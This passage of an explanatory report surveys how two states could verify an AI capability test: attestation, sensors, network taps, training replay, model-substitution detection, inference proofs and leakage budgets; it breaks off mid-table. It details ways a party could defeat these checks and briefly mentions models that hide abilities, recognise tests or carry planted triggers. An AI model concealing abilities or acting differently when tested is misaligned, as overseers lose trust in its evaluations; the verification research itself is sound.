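An attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the building, so A could claim to be using a guarded cloud while answering B's check from a laboratory. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap with Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which combines the CPU's attestation with a report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A TPM is a separate security chip in the server, or a software version of one that the cloud company provides. The cloud company certifies its own TPMs, so a valid report shows that the TPM belongs to that company.

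B also has to know that both reports come from the same machine. Otherwise A could pair a CPU report from its laboratory with a TPM report borrowed from a real cloud server. The check works like this:

1. B sends a fresh random number to the confidential virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine obtains one signed report from the CPU and another from the TPM. Both include the number.
3. The CPU and the TPM have each kept running hashes of the same start-up process, so B compares them. If they differ, the reports come from different machines.
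4. If someone other than the cloud company installed the host software, B makes a further check. The CPU's report contains a hash of the key that signed the TPM report, and that key is usable only if the approved host software has started.

The team built a prototype on Intel machines in Google's cloud. AMD's confidential virtual machines currently lack the running record that step 3 needs.

*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) compares DCEA with a simpler Intel scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). When the cloud company installs a machine, the machine creates an identity, and the company signs a token confirming that the identity is in its inventory. The CPU then includes the identity in every attestation. POE is easier to adopt than DCEA but does not check the host software.

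Both methods depend on the cloud company to guard its buildings. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation and future sales than it could gain from an attack. A proof from A's own data centre would be worthless to B because A would be certifying itself. A proof from a third country's cloud is more useful, but only if the operator stays honest. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, a colluding operator could carry a certified machine out of the building, and the machine would keep producing valid proofs until its token expired or the operator updated its records.

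DCEA's security proof also assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures, but someone with a key stolen through TEE.fail can forge the CPU's. A and B would therefore still need a list of approved machines, and people on site to make sure those machines are not moved.

### Seals, sensors and guards

A tamper-evident enclosure only has to show that someone opened the case, not prevent an attack like TEE.fail. Harack and colleagues suggest surrounding the machines with overlapping sensors, such as ordinary and infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers. Well-chosen sensors detect a hand in the rack but don't reveal what the chips are computing, so A can accept many of them without risking its secrets.

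Poorly chosen sensors can leak data. A meter that reads a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can do so even with confidential computing switched on, while a combined total does not pose the same risk.

The machines could also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to alter one unnoticed. But AI chips often fail, so a missing answer is only weak evidence of tampering. Someone also has to replace the broken parts, and one of B's inspectors would need to watch each repair. This would be manageable at a test site with a few dozen GPUs but a heavy burden at a full-sized data centre.

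Seals and sensors are not enough by themselves. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to design and manufacture. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya considers full protection against a highly capable attacker unlikely in the near future and thinks it may never be possible. One reason is that a state can practise in secret on replicas of the equipment until an attack works reliably. Cankaya therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards watch the equipment for as long as it is in use.

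### Moving some of the checks off the chip

Harack and colleagues, in their report for the University of Oxford, describe an ideal called verifiable confidential computing, which would let A keep its computations secret and still prove exactly and completely what they were. No existing system achieves this, but the report sets out two approaches that come close.

In both, B receives hashes of the data and code that A's machines use, and A later sends the original data to a neutral data centre. Software there confirms that the data match the hashes and runs B's tests on them.

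One approach produces the hashes using the confidential mode that leading AI chips already have. A and B could introduce it quickly, but it would be subject to every weakness of those chips. The other uses devices on the network cables that hash whatever passes through. Making these devices does not require the most advanced chip factories, so A and B could make them together. Harack and colleagues think focused work might deliver such hardware in as little as several months, whereas a new security feature inside the AI chip would take several years to spread. A and B could also run both approaches at once, so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated roots of trust.

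Even with the network devices, A and B still rely partly on the chip, because both approaches use confidential computing in the neutral data centre to keep A's weights and B's tests apart. The arrangement is still an improvement because both sides guard the building that holds the chip. Neither approach is enough when a model uses outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send or receive data through them unseen. A test of hacking skills would therefore have to keep its simulated network inside the site.

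To avoid relying on a single safeguard, Baker and colleagues propose "six layers" of verification: security features in AI chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully built, should be able to verify compliance on its own. The proposal covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so parts of it do not suit a test that lasts a day. A power meter might reveal a second large model running beside the declared one, but it would be unlikely to detect someone copying a few hundred questions.

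The layers that rely on people may be more useful to A and B than they first appear. Rigging a test takes engineers, guards and officials, and any of them might talk, though the chance of that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. These layers also need little new technology. By contrast, Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and no one has yet built the small, jointly secured clusters that would analyse the data.

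### Recording now and re-running later

In Cankaya's design, each side relies on computers from its own suppliers instead of looking for a processor that both sides trust. No result comes out unless the computers agree. The only parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. They include glass splitters that copy a light signal, one-way optical links, and shielded enclosures. A splitter can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

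The design is meant to monitor everything that a group of A's servers sends and receives, but A and B could use it to check a single test. Recording runs all the time:

1. A's servers receive a request and answer it. A network tap on the cable copies all the traffic in both directions.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes. It adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden data.
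3. A's equipment converts the tap's light signal into electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. It can also vary the timing. A splitter returns a copy of the new signal so that B's tap can confirm that A has not changed the hashes.
4. A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
5. A stores the traffic and writes an index of what each stretch of hashes contains.

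B can check any part of this record later:

6. B picks hashes at random and sends the list through a one-way link into a guarded room in A's data centre.
7. A supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
8. Three separate groups of computers check the traffic against the hashes and re-run the model. A trusts one group, B another, and a third party the last.
9. Each group decides whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list.
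10. If all three agree, the room releases a very short result to both sides.

If A cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, A may have lied about the model or the settings, or something may have broken. If the three groups disagree, no result comes out. Cankaya lets the parties decide how to investigate. They also have to limit such failures, because B's computers could disagree on purpose to leak one bit to B each time.

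If B does not have a trustworthy chip fast enough to re-run A's model, it can use an ordinary GPU and supervise it with a small, simple computer of its own. This computer gives the GPU the inputs but not the answer that A claims to have got. A rigged GPU that has not received the answer can match it only by doing the calculation correctly.

The comparison is cleanest if the re-run matches the original to the last digit. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order of additions depends on how the GPU divides the work. Cankaya's solution is to record what determines that order, including the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the work is split among chips, and the number of requests handled together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated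 exact re-running as a proof of concept on a model with about 4 billion weights, which is about 250 times smaller than a model with a trillion weights.

B does not have to re-run everything, because the arithmetic of sampling is the same as for chips. Cankaya adds an argument about motives. Let *d* be the chance of detection, *c* the cost of being caught and *g* the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay if

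*d* × *c* > *g*

A state that breaks the rules every day has to escape detection every time, so even sparse checks should deter it. The argument is weaker for the theft of weights, because a thief has to succeed only once and keeps the weights even if the victim finds out.

The design also protects A's secrets better than B's. A keeps a readable copy of the recorded traffic, which would include any question B asked the model on A's servers. B could send its questions directly into the guarded room, but A monitors that connection. Even if B encrypted the questions, A's computers in the room would have to decrypt them to do their share of the work. B would then depend on the room's walls and output checks to stop those computers from passing the questions to A.

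### What still needs testing

Cankaya published the draft to invite corrections, and it contains open questions about nearly every part. Its step-by-step account also begins with all the equipment correctly installed, so it does not cover how to get there. For A and B, the most important gaps are these:

- **Network taps.** Companies already use taps on a large scale, and the Frankfurt stock exchange's network has 60 tapping and recording devices. But the version in which distrustful processors check one another still needs engineering work and attempts to break it. Engineers are also still finding out whether simple glass splitters work at the speeds of the links inside AI clusters.
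- **Traffic filters.** The design needs a filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The most advanced one that Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch. Nobody has yet built one with fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with.
- **The guarded room.** B's computers work on A's weights there, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. How to install those computers, power them and feed them data securely is unresolved.
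- **Hidden channels.** A could try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second and leaves open whether a skilled team could still run undeclared work.
- **False alarms.** A failed match might be cheating or a faulty part. The parties would have to learn how often innocent errors occur before they could accuse anyone.

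Cankaya's target is a system that states can deploy within weeks or months for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Given the list above, the timetable looks optimistic.

A zero-knowledge proof might eventually replace the guarded room. It proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about the secret inputs. Current versions are slow. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens.

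### The precedent of warhead inspection

Arms-control researchers faced a similar problem long before AI. When a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, an inspector may want to confirm that an object is a real warhead. A radiation detector can help, but its full reading could reveal how the warhead is built. The host must therefore know that the detector leaks no secrets, and the inspector that the host has not rigged it to approve a fake.

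The standard safeguard is an information barrier, in which a computer analyses the reading and shows the inspector only the conclusion. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect in full, and reports only "go" or "no-go". TRIS uses custom hardware for one operation, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum in an isolated environment.

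According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. This is one argument for letting each side bring its own computers.

Suspicion of a rival's equipment has also blocked cooperation. Harack and colleagues recount that the United States considered giving Pakistan technology to secure its nuclear arsenal. Pakistan's government feared that the devices might let Washington stop it from using its weapons, and no method available at the time could show whether this was true.

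An AI test is harder than a warhead inspection in several ways. A barrier for warheads can run on very simple electronics, while a frontier model needs some of the most complex chips ever made. B's questions also have to stay secret, because A could train its model on them. A warhead inspector's method doesn't need that secrecy, since a host that knows how the detector works still cannot change how plutonium radiates. Finally, stolen weights are ready to run, whereas a stolen radiation reading gives a rival only clues about a weapon it would still have to build.

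## Proving that the right model was tested

Guards, sensors and uncompromised chips protect the file A brings to the test, but they don't prove that it contains the model A uses. If A brings a weaker model, B gets an accurate score for the wrong model. This is a tempting way to cheat, because A passes the test and keeps using the better model.

B has to settle three questions before it can rely on a score:

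1. Did the tested model come out of the training run that A declared?
2. Is it the model that A's companies and agencies now use?
3. Does A have a stronger model that it never declared?

### What a matching hash covers

Scher and Thiergart propose comparing the hash of a model's weights and code after training, during the test and in deployment. An agreement could require every deployed copy to run in an enclave that makes this comparison. A popular model runs on many machines, so B could challenge a random selection of them without warning, but this works only if A's list of machines is complete.

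A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are. Developers change their models all the time, and the size of a change in behaviour has little to do with whether the hash changes:

| What A changes | Hash of the weights | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses the weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 4 (quantisation) | Completely different | Usually small |
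| Trains the model a little further to fix a fault | Completely different | Anything from nothing noticeable to a new ability |
| Rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation | Same | Different answers, sometimes very different |
| Gives the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run programs | Same | Possibly large new abilities |
| Removes a filter that blocks dangerous requests | Same | The model answers questions it used to refuse |

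A model's output can go badly wrong while its weights stay the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped its model from choosing the most likely next words. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout, because the bug affected the step that picks words.

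B could ask for separate hashes of the weights, the inference code, the system prompt, the tools and the filters. A mismatch would show which part had changed, and the agreement could specify which parts have to match. If A has promised not to deploy a model that can break into networks, B should care most about the weights and tools. A matching filter would reassure B less, because A's own agencies could switch it off. Some tools, such as search engines, run on other computers and change independently, so a matching hash of the code that connects to them does not guarantee that the model receives the same results.

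### Signed records of each change

If every small update required a new test, A would either stop fixing faults or stop cooperating. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a cryptographically secured record of changes, as software developers already do for ordinary programs. B could then ask whether the deployed model differs from the tested one by only a few changes.

Such a record could work like this. Whenever A updates the model, an enclave loads the old weights *W*ᵢ and the new weights *W*ᵢ₊₁. It signs a statement containing both hashes and the distance between the two sets of weights. B checks that the statements form an unbroken chain from the tested model to the deployed one, then adds up the distances. The total movement cannot exceed their sum:

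‖*W*ₙ − *W*₀‖ ≤ ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₂ − *W*₁‖ + … + ‖*W*ₙ − *W*ₙ₋₁‖

Once the sum passes an agreed limit, A has to submit the model for a new test.

The limit on how far the weights may move is hard to choose because the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effect on behaviour. Swapping two interchangeable units, along with their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers. A short round of extra training may add an ability or plant a hidden trigger while barely changing the weights. A limit would save B some unnecessary tests, but B should also run a few surprise tests on models that stay within it.

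*PAL*M* shows how an enclave could produce the individual links. Its software hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation, and the hardware signs these hashes together with the operation's name. For quantisation, the signed statement covers the original model, the compressed model and the method. B can then accept that a 4-bit file was made from the 16-bit file it tested, without seeing either file. Compressing a Llama model with 8 billion weights took 813 seconds with these steps and 774 without them.

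The same method can link a model to its training data. Training sets are often too large for an enclave's memory, so the enclave reads them from an ordinary disk in random order, and the machine's operator could alter them there. *PAL*M* hashes each record *d*ᵢ together with its position *i* as it arrives, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime *q*:

*h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ, *n*) mod *q*

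The product changes if a record is replaced or altered, but not if the records are read in a different order. In the team's test, training GPT-2 took 425 minutes with this check and 401 without. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, slowed by about 2% at most. When a single answer was attested, measurement and attestation took 46–66% of the total time, mostly for hashing the weights, compared with 4–11% over a session of 50 prompts.

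These results fall short of what A and B need. The GPT-2 version has 124 million weights, and the design assumes that a model fits into the memory of one GPU. *PAL*M* leaves training across many machines to future work, but frontier models are always trained that way. It also depends on trusting the Intel and NVIDIA chips, so a stolen attestation key would let A forge any link in the chain.

### Re-running parts of the training

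A can also train a weak model just for the test. Its hash would match at every later check, so B needs evidence that the weights came from the large training run that A declared. According to *OVIG* (2026), replaying parts of the training gives more direct evidence than studying the finished model, whose behaviour may not reveal that the training departed from the declared procedure.

*SciCheck* (2026) uses a version of this for scientific work. Adapted to A and B, it would run as follows:

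1. A divides the training run into segments of equal length and saves the weights at the end of each.
2. A combines the hashes of these checkpoints into a tree and publishes the hash at its root. A can no longer change a checkpoint, but it can prove that any one of them belongs to the tree without showing the others.
3. A random number that did not exist before this commitment selects the segments to check.
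4. Computers in a guarded room load the starting weights *W*₀ and the training data for a selected segment, and repeat the steps.
5. They compare their final weights *W*′ with A's final weights *W*:

*e* = ‖*W*′ − *W*‖ / ‖*W* − *W*₀‖

For an honestly reported segment, *e* is close to zero. B also checks that the last checkpoint of the run has the same hash as the tested model.

The cost depends on how much of the run B repeats. Repeating 1% of a run as expensive as GPT-4's would cost roughly $780,000.

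Because of rounding differences, which Cankaya's design also has to control, *e* is rarely exactly zero. *EigenAI* (2026) notes that these differences occur even between successive NVIDIA generations, the A100 and the H100. Unless B can reproduce A's set-up exactly, it has to allow some tolerance, and A can hide a manipulation smaller than that tolerance.

A could also join two different runs. Suppose A uses the first nine-tenths of the large run it declared, then switches to the final tenth of a small run that produced the weak model. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join. If B repeats 100 of 10,000 segments, it has a 1% chance of selecting the false one. Baker and colleagues call joining runs "glue-ing" and consider it a more viable defence to run tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking whether the weights jump unusually far between neighbouring checkpoints.

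A could also falsify the model's training history while leaving the final model unchanged. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes "spoofing", in which someone constructs a second training record that uses different data but ends at the same weights. A might do this to hide that it trained the model on, say, records of real computer break-ins. This matters less for a test of abilities, since B still tests the correct weights, but it would matter a great deal if the agreement restricted training data. As a safeguard, Baker and colleagues mention a verifiably random data order, which makes it harder for A to choose convenient data afterwards.

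### Identifying a model from its answers

B may have no access to A's machines and only be able to send questions to A's public service. Researchers have mainly studied this situation in cases where customers suspect that a provider is saving money by using a cheaper model than advertised.

The simplest methods fail to detect small changes to a model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained programs to distinguish the answers of four models from those of compressed versions of the same models. The programs were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of program had been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because it can rarely state its own size or precision and the system prompt can instruct it to give another name.

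A statistical test can compare many answers at once, but it can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a real substitution. Its power is the share of real substitutions that it detects. Cai and colleagues found that one established test, set to flag honest providers 5% of the time, usually had a power close to 5% for compressed versions of smaller models, which is no better than flagging providers at random.

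Honest providers make substituted models harder to detect by running the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for this. The tester feeds each answer into its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how likely the model would be to produce that text. It then adjusts the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, until the answers as a whole are about as likely as expected. Answers that remain very unlikely probably came from another model, and if there are too many of them, the tester flags the provider.

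On 26 services that the team classed as honest, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The team then simulated providers that secretly answer 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in fees. Under ordinary user settings, the method always caught a model from another company that stood in for Qwen3.8-27B. It caught the previous Qwen release 69% of the time when an outside provider hosted it, but never when the developer's own platform did. Doubling the number of requests made no difference. This is the worst place to fail for A and B, because A would host its own models and could easily swap one version for another.

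Karvonen and colleagues get much more out of each answer by fixing the random numbers. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. Many services then add a random number *g*ᵢ, scaled by the temperature *T*, and choose the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

If the provider and the tester start from the same seed, they draw the same random numbers. An honest provider should then choose the same token as the tester almost every time, with differences caused only by rounding. These differences add up over a long answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different texts. Their method avoids this by checking each token separately, given the text before it. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

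The method, Token-DiFR, detected compression to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It detected most of the subtler changes with larger samples of up to a few thousand tokens. For one of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and tester used different GPUs, although combining the scores differently helped. Karvonen and colleagues also tried an attack in which the provider adjusts the temperature to disguise a compressed model. Token-DiFR still detected the compression, but a simpler test did not.

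A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short summaries of the model's internal calculations instead of the tokens. It detected the same compression with two tokens and needs no shared seed. But it cannot show that the provider picked the tokens honestly, and the provider has to record the summaries and send them with the answers.

All these tests have two weaknesses in a dispute between states. The first is that the tester needs a trusted copy of the model, which B doesn't have if A's weights are secret. The enclave or guarded room could provide a reference instead by recording the tested model's answers to a set of B's prompts with known seeds. B would later send the same prompts to A's public service from ordinary accounts. The second weakness is that a provider that recognises an audit can route it to the correct model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*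 (2025) warns, so A must not learn which prompts these are.

The other weakness is the assumption that a provider would cheat to save money. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider who fakes the internal summaries has to run the correct model anyway, which removes the saving. But A would cheat to conceal an ability, so it would willingly pay to run two models. It could also keep the tested model on its public service and give the stronger one only to its intelligence agency.

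### What equal scores can show

B could instead repeat the original test on the deployed model and compare the scores. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as a way to gain some confidence that the deployed model is the one that was tested. The comparison doesn't require seeds or weights, but it requires many questions.

Suppose the tested model answered 70% of questions correctly, and B wants to notice if the deployed model gets only 65%. B accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If each test uses its own random sample of questions, the number needed per test is

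*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.70 − 0.65)² ≈ 1,370

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much chance affects the two scores. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, small falls are very expensive to detect:

| Fall from 70% to | Questions per test |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 350 |
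| 65% | About 1,370 |
| 68% | About 8,400 |
| 69% | About 33,000 |

Under the same assumptions, a test with 41 tasks, like the cyber benchmark for Kimi K3, would reliably detect only falls of nearly 30 percentage points or more.

Asking the same questions both times reduces the number of questions B needs, because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 10% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, B needs about 470 questions. But A may have recorded the questions the first time and trained the deployed model on them, so B can reuse them only if they stayed secret during the first test. If B tests an unchanged model every month at the 5% significance level, it also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

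Even a very large test that finds no difference between two models does not prove that they are the same. When CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, the unrelated models DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 scored within a point of each other. Two models can reach the same total by answering different questions correctly, and they may differ greatly in an ability that the test leaves out. A lower score doesn't prove that a different model was substituted, either. According to Karvonen and colleagues, when Moonshot AI compared companies that offered its Kimi K2 model, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version in their tool use. A faulty setting can cause that as easily as a different model can.

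### Proofs that do not rely on a trusted chip

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that particular weights produced a particular answer. A publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights, and then attaches a proof to each answer. B checks each proof against the commitment without needing the weights. If proofs from the tested and deployed models both pass against the same commitment, the models have the same weights, even if A owns every machine and controls the chip maker.

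The time needed to generate such proofs has fallen quickly. The table's figures for Sable and FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and the rest come from a survey, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The systems prove different things on different hardware, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| System | What it proves | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
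|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | A complete sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token after a window of 1,024, from a model with 401 billion weights | About 111 tokens of the window per second | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | Yes |

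Proving an answer with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it. That is too slow for everything a busy service produces, but not for a single test. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving the 1,370 answers in the example above would cost about $88 and take one GPU 35 hours. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more, and a simulated break-in can run far beyond the 16,384 tokens that Solberg measured.

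Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so each one leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model, and he recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve, from Anthropic, is closer to what A would accept because it hides the weights. According to Solberg, it does not check the model's random choice of words, and it accepts a reply that someone has cut short as complete. FlashProve competes with Solberg's own system but is ahead of it on secrecy and model size.

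These proofs apply to a slightly altered model because Sable uses exact whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. A would have to deploy the whole-number version. Otherwise, B's proof would apply to a model that is only similar to the deployed one.

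Proofs of training are much further from being practical. VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning step it proves, and a full training run has many more steps, each of them larger. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this by proving only how well a finished model performs on text that the auditor chooses. Proving the operations it covers took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion, which would come to about a day and a half for a trillion. The proof does not cover the training run that produced the model, so B would still need to re-run parts of that run.

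### Models that A never declared

Every method so far starts from a file, training record or service that A supplies. Suppose A trains two models in separate data centres and declares only one. The declared model has a genuine training record, its hashes match, and its public service gives the expected answers. All of this would be true whether or not the second model existed, so no check of the declared model can reveal the second. To find it, B has to look at A's other resources.

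Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and Scher and Thiergart describe how a state could account for them. A declares its AI chips and what each has been doing, and B confirms a sample of that work by re-running it. What remains is

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − confirmed work

If A has 100,000 chips, they provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If A can account for 95% of these, 10.8 million are unaccounted for. Suppose a model like the tested one takes 20 million chip-hours to train. A could not have trained a second one with the unaccounted chip-hours from one quarter, but it could have with those from two, so B has to keep a running total. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, one quarter's unaccounted chip-hours would be enough to train such a model eight months later.

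The sum is only as accurate as the count of chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. The count also needs to include small sites, since developers can increasingly spread one training run across several locations. One remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send out text but too slow for joint training with other groups.

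Chip accounting would also miss a dangerous model that took little computing power to make. A could fine-tune a copy of the declared model for hacking, or start from weights it had stolen or downloaded. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining the weights to one or a few closely watched data centres, so B knows where every copy is running. This would require security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff and government from taking a copy.

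Staff may know things that the chip records leave out. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could be ready in less than a year. Whistleblowers would need guaranteed asylum and a way to report under intense state surveillance. Interviewers would question staff on neutral ground, with guarantees for the staff's safety. Fewer people could inform on a small team secretly fine-tuning a model than on a project building a data centre.

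Intelligence services can look for the effects of a hidden model. A state will find it hard to conceal that AI has automated large parts of its economy, and B can compare what it sees with the abilities of the declared model. Spies might also learn of a secret project, or steal the model so that B can test it. Scher and Thiergart write that two uses of advanced AI, developing more AI and carrying out cyber operations, may be difficult to detect from outside. The promise in the example, not to deploy a model that can break into networks, concerns cyber operations.

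## Setting access, releasing results and judging the score

Once B knows which model it is testing, A and B have to agree on how closely B may examine it and what may leave the test room afterwards.

### What each level of access adds

Most outside testers today see only a model's answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

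| Level | What B can do | What B can learn | What A risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Which abilities appear when B asks in the right way | B learns ways around the safeguards |
| Grey box | Also train the model on its own examples (fine-tuning), and see how likely the model thought each word was | Which abilities the model has but does not normally show | B works out the model's size and parts of its design |
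| White box | Also read and change all the signals inside the model | Whether the model hides something that its answers do not reveal | B reconstructs some of the weights |

With black-box access, B can try only a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the result depends heavily on B's skill at choosing them. Fine-tuning reduces this dependence, because a little training on the task may bring out an ability that the model has but isn't using. With white-box access, B can look for internal signals that the model is being dishonest or has recognised the test, then alter those signals and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

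Even small additions to access can reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's design from the word probabilities it returned. But A can share some of the most useful information without revealing much. For example, a model may leave a dangerous question unanswered because it lacks the knowledge or because its system prompt forbids an answer. B can tell these cases apart more easily if A shares the prompt.

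Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer grey-box access today. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. To reduce the risk of white-box testing, they suggest letting testers work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In a test between A and B, the interface would have to run in an enclave or a guarded room. Otherwise, A could feed B false signals.

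### An interface that hides the weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the ICML 2026 paper that calls the underlying hardware "production-ready", proposes such an arrangement. A standard interface inside the protected machine gives the evaluator analytical signals but not the raw weights. Anything the evaluator takes out must pass through a controlled channel, which limits how much it could extract. The paper describes three versions that divide trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part.

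The proposal is meant to find problems that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer failed to remove. The paper calls for a small pilot facility to build and test the interface.

The enclave audit that Pour Demain tried out on Tinfoil's platform has a similar design. According to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, by Tinfoil's McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), the audit lets an auditor record and alter a model's internal signals, see which specialised parts of the model handle each word, and measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer.

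McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing slowed these inspections by 33–38% compared with unprotected inspections, which are already slow. In one set of measurements, an ordinary unprotected run took 0.445 seconds, an unprotected inspection 1.567 seconds and a protected inspection 2.168 seconds. A protected inspection would therefore take B almost five times as long as an ordinary run. Most of the extra time comes from the inspection tool stopping the CPU from bundling its instructions to the GPU. Better software could save some of that time.

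### A budget for what leaves the room

A and B could set a leakage budget, a limit on how much data may leave through the exit channel. Suppose A's model has a trillion weights at one byte each, so the file is 1 TB. Even if B filled a 1 MB written report entirely with stolen weights, B would get only a millionth of them.

Raw internal signals are much larger. Suppose the model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,384 values of two bytes for every token:

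16,384 values × 2 bytes × 100 layers ≈ 3.3 MB per token

After about 305,000 tokens, the signals take up more space than the weights. A test with 1,370 questions would pass that point if each question and its answer came to more than about 220 tokens.

| What leaves the room after a million tokens | Size | Compared with the 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Negligible |
| A written report | 1 MB | One millionth |
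| One two-byte warning score per token | 2 MB | Two millionths |
| The text itself, at about four bytes per token | 4 MB | Four millionths |
| All raw signals | 3.3 TB | More than three times as large |

B should therefore analyse the signals inside the protected machine and export only the conclusions. A small program could read the signals for each token and output one number showing how strongly they resemble those of a model hiding something. This would cut the exported data by a factor of 1.6 million. The two sides should also limit the total data exported across all tests, or B could collect a little more each time.

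A budget limits how much B can smuggle out but does not show whether B has smuggled anything. A 1 MB report is the same size whether its last decimal places contain measurements or stolen data. A small leak can also do great damage. The encryption key for the weights file may be only 32 bytes long, and if B intercepted the encrypted file on its way to the site, those 32 bytes would let it decrypt the whole terabyte. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights file can be highly sensitive.

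The budget protects A much better than B. At 700 characters each, all 1,370 questions fit into 1 MB, so a limit on output to A that is tight enough to protect the weights would still let the whole test through. B needs a much stricter limit on what A receives, ideally a few bits.

### Deciding who sees the result

The result itself may need to stay secret. If A's model breaks into a simulated network in three attempts out of ten, B learns something about a weapon that A might use. B also learns from a failure, which suggests that A's hackers can't yet rely on the model. In a test about biological weapons, the model's answers may contain instructions that neither side wants anyone to read.

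Besides choosing who receives the result, A and B have to decide how much detail it contains:

| What they release | What B learns | What A learns | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
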